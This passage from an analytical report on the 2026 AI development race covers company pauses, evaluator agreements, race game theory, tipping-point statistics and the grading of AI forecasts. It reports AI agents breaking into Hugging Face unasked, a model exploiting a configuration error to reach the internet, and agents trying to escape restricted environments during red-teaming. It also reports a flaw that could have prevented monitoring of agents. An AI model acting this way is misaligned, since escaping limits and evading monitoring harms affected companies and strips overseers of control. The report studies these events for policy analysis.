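OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out at the beginning of September and scored about 57 on the same version of the index, so rivals overtook it within about ten weeks. The companies also competed on price. Google introduced another model, Gemini 4 Argon, at roughly a fifth of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for their best models, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI announced a 20% price cut in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and compared its model's scores and costs with those of Claude Fable 5.2. These events are evidence of strong competition, but they don't show that any company skipped a safety test.

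Spending has also grown quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware that year, 77% more than in 2025. As with military budgets, these totals cannot show whether the companies are reacting to each other or to the same customer demand.

If competitors kept pushing each other to go faster, or if AI were strongly speeding up its own development, measures of capability should rise faster and faster. Growth in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index sped up in 2024 but then stayed fairly steady at about 14 points a year up to September 2026. This is some evidence against both feedback loops, although an index point has no fixed meaning and the same gain may have become harder to achieve. However, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026,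 mainly because AI helps to build its successors. A change that recent would barely show in the index data.

### From the July break-in to the autumn pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei writes that the economic damage was minimal and that Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared the same month, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that *Pacing the Frontier* does not ask for a pause and that its signatories disagree about what they want. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked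 response in a crisis.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. At the end of the month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

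On 12 September, Amodei published his essay, which proposed three steps towards "pacing the frontier". First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this step lets others watch Anthropic, while any actual slowdown depends on other people. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman also promised to admit evaluators.

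About a week later, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. Reuters reported on 28 September that it had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments during the pause and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

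Governments acted in the same weeks. On 25 September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. Four days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor their systems and work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but that the steps are voluntary. President Trump had rejected a slowdown, telling critics that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports.

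The link from accident to restraint thus exists, and it worked within weeks where companies could act alone, but it was weak. OpenAI's two pauses took up about 25 days of the four and a half months between the break-in and the end of November, and each covered only part of its work. The slower parts of the loop had barely begun to operate by then. Outside assessors signed their agreements with OpenAI four months after the break-in, and the United States still had no federal law to slow development.

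### What became of the promises

OpenAI signed with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day, so their assessments cannot have influenced that launch. The model is the first OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

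Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, but the agreements give the assessors less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and must approve the models and documents that Transluce sees. OpenAI described METR's assessment as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement does not keep Altman's promise. He adds that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

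Some of the terms do protect the assessors. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information but cannot suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that an employee told them, they may report the refusal. These terms partly meet the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks for full editorial control, disclosure of the evaluators' access and no payment that depends on the findings.

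Anthropic then put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, and the weights are the numbers that make up the finished model. Amodei (2026) revealed the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also proposed federal legislation and wrote that Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

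At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points if it fully carries through to the finished model, which it probably won't. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to security and safety, and is moving more than 100 other employees. That could slow capability work for longer than the delay.

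Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. By Ord's theorem, any such minimum wait rules out a finite-time singularity, but 14 days still leaves room for 26 generations a year. If each generation doubled capability, the total increase over a year would be 67 million-fold. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow four to six generations a year, or a 16-fold to 64-fold increase on the same assumption. For now, a 14-day wait makes little difference. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 came out ten weeks apart, so the wait would have lengthened that interval by at most a fifth.

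A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published its own, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and for proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each new threshold. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Amodei wants the law to decide, whereas OpenAI relies on an agreement among developers and names no one to verify it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

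### How well the models fit

Tan claims that disasters short of a threat to human existence will not stop a race. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small example of such a warning, and the race continued. The pauses show that a warning can still have some effect, which is consistent with Tan's claim. Tan's formula also includes an exception, in which doubt about the safety of one's own system can delay deployment. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this exception. OpenAI withheld the model after tests lowered its confidence in it, then released a successor seven weeks later.

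This is weak support, because Tan models a single irreversible deployment in which the winner takes everything, whereas a company that delays a product can still sell the next one. The evidence would count clearly against Tan if a leading developer stopped for a long time after an accident while its rivals carried on, but none has done so.

Fudenberg and Koh's model fits the events too easily, because where racing and pacing are both equilibria, it is consistent with both restraint and the collapse of restraint. The September calls for a slowdown cannot test the model either, because they came before it.

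Their model rules out a firm holding back once it has fallen behind, in both the racing and the pacing pattern. Two days after OpenAI's September pause began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Artificial Analysis rated above GPT-6 Astra, yet OpenAI stayed paused for another nine days. Taken literally, this contradicts the model, but nine days is too short to distinguish a strategy of restraint from an urgent repair. Anthropic's delay may provide a better test. According to Lotz, Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. If a rival overtook Anthropic and the company still held back for months, neither pattern would explain its behaviour.

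The events also show why trust is difficult. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's other model, rational firms can stop safely if each immediately sees what the other does. OpenAI writes that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It has begun to publish its models' perplexity as a step towards a shared measure, but outsiders cannot verify the numbers. Even with perfect information, rivals could not have responded much to an 11-day pause. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Google announced Argon during that pause, but both companies must have started work on these models long before.

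Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators resembles the conditional strategy of copying a rival's last move, which appears in both the race experiment and the evolutionary models. But the resemblance weakens after the first exchange. When OpenAI gave its assessors less access than promised, a copying player in Anthropic's position would have cut its own evaluators' access. Anthropic instead announced further restrictions on itself two weeks later. One exchange is too little to identify a strategy, however, and a company that wanted outside evaluators anyway would have behaved the same way. Matching was also easy, because evaluators take up far less time than a halt to training.

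Amodei describes the spread of safe practices as a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This would be a reinforcing loop that favours safety. The arrival of evaluators at OpenAI two months after Anthropic's commitment is consistent with such a loop, but the evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that candidates may name a practice partly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic's method induces others to race for capability as well as safety, a tension Amodei admits.

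### Other reasons to hold back

Companies may pause for commercial reasons rather than from fear of a worldwide catastrophe. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lost customers and lawsuits can make an unsafe system expensive, and stolen weights would give a rival the results of an enormous investment. If safety work pays for itself by preventing such losses, the companies were not in a race over that work, and commercial interest explains the pauses without any of the models.

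Government pressure explains some of the timing. OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Voluntary measures might also persuade legislators that a stricter law is unnecessary. That motive fits OpenAI, which prefers an agreement among developers, better than it fits Anthropic, which is asking for a law. A law that slowed everyone would still help a company in the lead by making it harder to overtake.

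Anthropic may also have wanted to promote its share listing, which took place on 19 November, between Amodei's two essays. Alberto mentions that many people read the first essay as marketing for the listing. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on schedule ten days before the listing, while the delay affected a training run that nobody outside the company could see. The share price rose on the day Amodei revealed the delay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

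Yet the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and listed its recent delay of pretraining, which lasted more than a month, among the risks to investors. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. A company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to first disclose the delay as a risk.

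Alberto reports that Chinese critics called Amodei's pacing proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's essays give them some grounds for suspicion. He supports cooperation with China on safety, but he wants to keep export controls and says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. A shared slowdown would also be more attractive to the side that is ahead. Still, a plan meant only to hold back China would not require Anthropic to delay its own training. Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese competitors at 6 to 12 months at best. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

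This criticism matters for the models even if it is mistaken, because restraint in a stag hunt depends on trust. An American call for restraint does not build trust if Chinese leaders see it as a trick.

### One history, mostly told by the participants

Several of these causes operated at once, and nobody can rerun the autumn of 2026 without the break-in, the lawsuit or the listing. Researchers also have no similar developers without close competitors to use as a comparison, and they cannot observe the same companies after an accident that stayed secret. They could compare OpenAI with Google or Meta, but those companies also differ in their other businesses and in the incidents they have had. With so few developers, one chief executive's opinion can produce what looks like an industry-wide pattern.

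Outsiders also depend heavily on what the companies report. After the July break-in, the three outside investigators had six days on site at OpenAI and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported a flaw at OpenAI that could have prevented monitoring of hundreds of agents' actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay either, because they did not see the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts.

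Companies have more reason to announce a pause than to disclose that they dropped tests to keep up with a competitor. Public information therefore probably makes the balancing loop look stronger than it was, and the rivalry loop weaker.

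## Early-warning signals and forecasts: can a tipping point be seen coming?

Explaining the pauses of 2026 afterwards is easier than seeing a turning point in advance. Ecologists and climate scientists have tried to anticipate tipping points by measuring how quickly a system recovers from small shocks. In the lake example, recovery slowed as the tipping point approached, which researchers call critical slowing down.

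They seldom need to disturb the lake themselves, because the weather does so constantly. Suppose someone measures it at regular intervals Δt while it recovers at rate κ. By the next measurement, a fraction exp(−κΔt) of any departure from equilibrium remains. This fraction, ρ, is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next:

ρ = exp(−κΔt)

New shocks with variance σ² arrive in each interval. The variance V of the measurements therefore settles where V = ρ²V + σ², which gives

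V = σ²/(1 − ρ²)

The table shows both quantities when Δt is 1.

| Recovery rate κ | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.16σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.58σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5σ² |

As recovery slows, each measurement resembles the last one more closely, and the measurements vary more widely.

But slower recovery does not prove that a tipping point lies ahead. In Richardson's arms race between two identical countries, a shock to both arsenals fades at rate 1 − r, where r is how strongly each country reacts to the other. If r rises from 0.8 to 0.95, autocorrelation rises from 0.82 to 0.95, even though crossing the threshold at r = 1 leads to no second lasting state. The signal shows that the balancing loops are weakening relative to the reinforcing ones, which can happen with or without hysteresis. This bears on the doubts Kopp and colleagues raised about climate tipping points,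 since a rise in autocorrelation cannot establish that a change will be abrupt or irreversible.

### From lakes to stock markets

The best evidence for the method comes from experiments. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes one in which ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an untouched lake next to it. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The comparison makes the result more convincing because unusual weather would have affected both lakes. Drake and Griffen's *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010) argues that such signals can predict a population's extinction when a worsening environment causes it. In one of their tanks of water fleas, variance rose over 16 measurements as they drove the population towards a crash.

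Researchers cannot run such an experiment on the Earth's climate, so they study its past. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) found in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* that autocorrelation rose before each of eight ancient climate shifts.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012) object to tests of this kind in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They simulated 1,000 populations in an unchanging environment, so no tipping point was approaching, and 266 died out by chance. Many of these showed a stronger rise in variance and autocorrelation beforehand than the populations that survived. A population can collapse by chance only through a quick run of steps in the same direction, and such a run looks like slow recovery. Yet when the supposed warning appeared, the population was still more likely to recover than to collapse.

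The fallacy in the title comes from a 1968 California case. An expert had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts took this as proof of guilt. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match. Likewise, a researcher who collects only collapses from the historical record cannot tell how often the same pattern appeared without a collapse. The eight climate shifts may still have been real tipping points, but choosing them because they were abrupt makes the test too easy to pass.

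In a second paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), the same two researchers estimated how often the signals give false alarms. For each of three data sets, they fitted one model of a stable system and another of a system approaching a tipping point. They simulated both 500 times and checked whether a rising trend in variance could distinguish the two. They also tried a more demanding method, which compares how well the two models fit the data. The table shows how often each method gives a false alarm when it is sensitive enough to catch 90% of the approaching transitions.

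| Data | Measurements | False alarms from variance | False alarms from comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% |
| Ice-age climate record | 121 | 93% | 0% |

The conditions were favourable because the simulated systems had exactly the kind of tipping point that the methods assume. Even the 49% is worse than it looks, because if one system in ten is approaching a tipping point, only about one alarm in six would be correct.

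Financial markets resemble the AI race more than lakes do, because traders watch each other and adapt. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, analysed three American and two European stock indices. Autocorrelation in the Dow Jones index showed at most a weak trend before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, while variance rose strongly before all four. They infer that the markets were recovering from shocks as quickly as ever, but the shocks were getting bigger. In the formula above, doubling the size of the shocks quadruples the variance and leaves autocorrelation unchanged. A big enough shock can cause a crash even when the market is far from any tipping point.

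Rising variance might still be useful as an alarm. Over 115 years, the variance of the Dow rose strongly in 16 periods. Guttal and colleagues match nine of these to a crash or a smaller crisis and count seven as false alarms. The matching is generous, since one of the nine periods ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash it was matched to, and another began more than four years before the crash of 2000. Other researchers still regard crashes as tipping points and look for different signals. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets*, for example, looks for flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one.

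### What a warning signal for AI would have to measure

The accumulative hypothesis seems well suited to this method because it describes a society that slowly loses its ability to recover until a modest shock causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh draws the decline as a zigzag with temporary recoveries, but her time axis has no units, and she says the figure makes no specific predictions about timing. A test would need a variable that anyone can measure the same way for years, that normally stays around some level, and that undergoes frequent small shocks.

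Public trust in news might be a suitable measure if researchers surveyed people every week using the same question. They could then record how long trust took to return to its usual level after each widely shared fabricated video. If it took two weeks in 2026 and eight weeks in 2030 after videos of similar reach, that would be evidence of slowing down. Hospitals' recovery times after cyberattacks are another possible measure, but researchers would have to compare attacks of similar severity, since a longer recovery may only reflect a worse attack.

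For the race between developers, one could measure how many days each company spends on safety tests before a launch. The first difficulty is that there are too few launches. A company that releases a major model every ten weeks would take almost eight years to produce 40 measurements, the same number as in the simulated population with 49% false alarms. Analysts usually estimate autocorrelation within a moving window, often half the length of the series, which here would be 20 measurements. With so few, a true autocorrelation of 0.5 could easily be estimated as 0.2 or 0.8.

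Capability scores are more plentiful, but they rise steadily instead of fluctuating around a level. An analyst would have to subtract the trend first, and the result could depend on the method used. The tests also change. METR replaced its time-horizon measure with a new version in January 2026, and such a change can alter the level and spread of the scores even if the AI systems stay the same. Filling the gaps between releases with estimated values would make matters worse, because interpolation itself creates autocorrelation.

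People, unlike lakes, also respond to warnings. Traders who discover a reliable pattern in share prices exploit it until it disappears. If regulators saw safety testing recover more slowly after each rival's launch and prevented a collapse by stepping in, the warning would be recorded as a false alarm. But a company that saw the same data could conclude that its rivals were about to abandon restraint, and abandon it first.

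Because there are so few developers, a single decision can also tip the race without warning. In the stag hunt with a threshold of two thirds, restraint is stable while four of five developers hold back. If one of them stops, the share falls from 80% to 60%, and the other three gain by stopping too. The payoffs don't change, so there is no gradual approach to the tipping point for a statistical test to detect. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues more generally that a transition caused by chance gives no valid early warning. A theft of model weights or a war over Taiwan could tip the race just as suddenly, so the absence of a warning signal would offer little reassurance.

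### Three kinds of prediction

Lenton (2011) points out that early warning for the climate can mean knowing that an event could occur, judging that it is becoming more likely, or forecasting when it will happen. Predictions about AI vary in a similar way. A dated prediction states what will happen and by when, so anyone can check it. A conditional prediction states what will happen if some condition holds, so checking it requires knowing whether the condition held. A statement of possibility claims only that something can happen, so it would not be refuted if the event never occurred.

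Some warnings look more definite than they are. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that "kills very large numbers of people". He gave a deadline but no numerical probability, so he may still have been right about the chance even if May 2027 passes without such a disaster.

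Past data are of limited help in estimating the risk of a rare event. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, with the values used earlier, firms prefer racing at a hazard of 0.01 a year and regret it at 0.03. The probability of ten years without a disaster would be 90% at the lower hazard and 74% at the higher one, so even a quiet decade would be weak evidence about which hazard was correct.

### *AI 2027* and its grades

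*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) offers the most detailed set of dated predictions. In this scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research, automates coding and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the company slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy, but they considered 2027 only the most likely single year, and their median estimates were later.

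They have since graded their predictions by comparing the real pace of change with the scenario's. If a gain they expected in six months took a year, the pace was 50%. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, which several of them run, put the overall pace at about 65%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

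The latest grading, from August 2026, is more favourable. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of measures, because they dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had done badly. The result can also depend heavily on which version of the scenario's forecast is used. In the February grading, METR's time horizon was growing at 104% of the scenario's pace when measured against the underlying model, but at 66% when measured against the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error.

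The scenario's most important prediction for the feedback loop is that AI will make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In August, progress on this measure was well behind progress on the others, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. METR estimated in November that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI. That estimate measures something slightly different, but if it is right, the loop may be close to schedule at one company. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, Mother Jones reports.

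The forecasters moved their expected dates later during 2025, then earlier again in April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he expected the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but readers then have to check which version a later event confirms.

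Others read the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks that people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that the length of real research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* projected. He argues that benchmarks exaggerate progress because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

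### Forecasters who expected too little

Most other forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd finds that what they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months. He says his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

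The pattern has exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey on AI progress in 2025 whose respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. The actual score was 81%, according to AI Futures Project. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Progress that exceeds forecasts is not evidence of a tipping point, or even of a race. It would also happen if investment increased, or if forecasters wrongly assumed that a trend would slow down.

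### Predictions made before the event

The mathematical models of the race don't predict dates. Their predictions depend on conditions, most of which nobody has measured. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that more teams usually mean more danger, but checking this would require knowing the probability of disaster with three developers and with five. Using the evolutionary models would require knowing the risk and the speed advantage of unsafe work. Tan describes a "suicide region" in which states could knowingly deploy at a loss, but predicting that they would requires establishing what they believe.

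Laboratory games allow a proper test of predictions, because the experimenter sets the conditions. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would act more safely when the risk was higher, but the players did not. Barrett and Dannenberg's prediction about uncertain thresholds held, but their game did not involve a race.

*AI 2027* comes closest to a test of forecasting in the real race, because some of its dated predictions are about the competitors. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025, but the February grading found a lead of no more than two months among the top American companies. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects under state control by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of that in August. It was more accurate about the gap between the two countries. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind, and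 one analysis in the August update puts them about four months behind.

The date for its central prediction, a rapid takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, has not yet arrived. In August the forecasters also clarified that their dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. So if regulation or an agreement between companies slowed AI research in 2027, the absence of a takeoff that year would not count against their latest forecast.

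## Policy advice drawn from the models

Researchers can use the race models to study what regulation or an agreement between companies might change. They alter one part of a model, such as a payoff, a speed or what each developer can see, and work out how the players then behave. The same policy can reduce the danger in one model and increase it in another, usually because the models differ in an untested assumption.

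### What rivals can see

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model, teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the trailing team, and losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It will therefore undercut the leader if s is greater than Δ/e, so a leader that is barely ahead can keep its lead only by choosing very little safety. If enmity is at its maximum of 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third and the average chance of disaster is at least 67%. The chance is 50% when neither team knows anyone's capability, including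 its own.

Fudenberg and Koh see secrecy as the danger. In an extension of their pacing model, a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys the new system. A firm that secretly abandons the agreed pace builds a lead during this delay and keeps it after its rival notices and starts racing too. The table shows the longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing, with the values used earlier (r = 0.10, α = 0.08, β = 0.04 and g = 0.5).

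| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.021 | About 8 months |
| 0.025 | 3.5 years |
| 0.03 | 8.2 years |
| 0.04 or more | Pacing survives any delay |

With these values, a delay of a few months matters only when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Secrecy would matter more if AI greatly accelerated research. If full speed rose tenfold while safety research continued as before, half a year of secret racing would produce a lead 19 times as large. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay by tracking models before deployment. A shorter delay makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is.

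The two results differ because the players learn different things and have different ways to respond. Armstrong's teams learn how close the contest is just before making their only decision. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has broken the pace and can respond by racing, which discourages breaking it. An evaluator who reported only whether a company had stayed within an agreed limit would let rivals respond to a breach without telling them how close they were to overtaking the company.

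Verification can also help early in a race but do harm near the end. Tan expects it to calm two states while both are far from AGI, because each can see that the other poses no immediate threat. But a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own, because it expects no later move and the continuing game has become a single decision. Tan would therefore combine verification with an agreement to share the prize.

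### How many developers, and how much computing power

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the risk of catastrophe, because the firms together spend more of it on speed. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams usually mean more risk, and in the evolutionary model the dilemma zone grows when five developers compete for one prize instead of two. All three models assume that first place is worth much more than second, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. We can also infer little from the fixed-pool result about a newcomer that brings its own money and staff.

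A regulator could limit each firm's resources instead of the number of firms. In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe reverses at the critical market size, above which reaching AGI has a negative expected value for a firm. A cap on computing power would therefore make AGI safer on one side of that size and more dangerous on the other. To predict which effect a cap would have, the regulator would need to know whether reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the companies building it, which the companies themselves may not know.

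Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that the work began with questions about market structure, including whether there should be just one firm. The paper says that consolidation, resource limits, commitment devices and the entry of a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances.

Consolidation has a drawback that the probability of catastrophe does not measure. A company or state that controlled the only AGI could dominate the economy, and people might be unable to vote it out or buy from anyone else. Governments normally counter such power by encouraging competition, the opposite of consolidation. A government that announced it would allow only one developer might also start a race to become that developer.

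### Sanctions, rewards and promises

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add sanctions and rewards to their evolutionary model, in which a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. A safe developer can sanction a rival that skips precautions by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge, but loses some speed itself. It can instead reward a safe rival by giving up some of its own speed to help that rival go faster.

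Without either measure, safe practice spreads only when the risk is above 0.78, though developers as a group do better with safety once the risk is above 0.33. Suppose a sanction lowers both speeds by 1, so that the safe developer stops and the unsafe one slows from 1.5 to 0.5. The unsafe developer still wins but takes about three times as long, which cuts its earnings per round, and the threshold at which safe practice spreads falls to 0.60. If the sanction lowers both speeds by 1.5, neither developer can finish, and the threshold falls to 0.33. Developers can still gain from using a sanction that stops their own work, because they lose nothing when they meet others that use it.

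When the risk is below 0.33, strong sanctions can do harm by the model's standard. Suppose a sanction reduces the safe developer's speed by 0.3 and its unsafe rival's by 1. The safe developer then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the safe developer wins. Safe practice then spreads even at a risk of 0.2, where developers would earn 60 per round if all were unsafe and only 50 if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, because it suppresses risky innovation that would have benefited the population.

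Rewards avoid this problem only because they are weak. A developer that rewards others falls behind safe developers that accept rewards and give none, so rewarding remains rare. Unsafe work can therefore still spread when the risk is low. In the dilemma zone, sanctions work at least as well as rewards unless the rewards are large and add much more speed than they take from the giver. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows the risk, and sanctions better when a high risk is clear early on, as with new aircraft or medical products.

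This argument counts only the developers' earnings. In the earlier example that included harm to the public, safe development was better overall when the risk exceeded about 3%, so punishing unsafe work would be a mistake only below that level. If the possible harm is a global catastrophe, the case against sanctions mostly disappears.

A regulator may still not know which side of the boundary it is on. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for a rule that works without this knowledge. Before a race, each of two developers can promise to work safely, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that breaks its promise faces a penalty from its rival or an outside institution. One that never promised can take risks without penalty, but in the main version of the model, developers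 willing to promise also work unsafely when their rival refuses.

Refusing therefore gives a developer no advantage over such a rival. Two developers that promise earn 50 each per round, and two that don't earn 75(1 − p) each, so a pair does better by promising when p is above 0.33 and by refusing when it is below. Safety becomes better for developers as a group at the same boundary. The penalties are essential, because at a risk of 0.6 a developer that promised and then cheated without penalty would average 60, compared with 50 when both keep their promises. In the simulations, some cheats survived when punishment was inefficient. The promises in the White House accord of 2026 are voluntary and unenforceable, with no penalties for breaking them.

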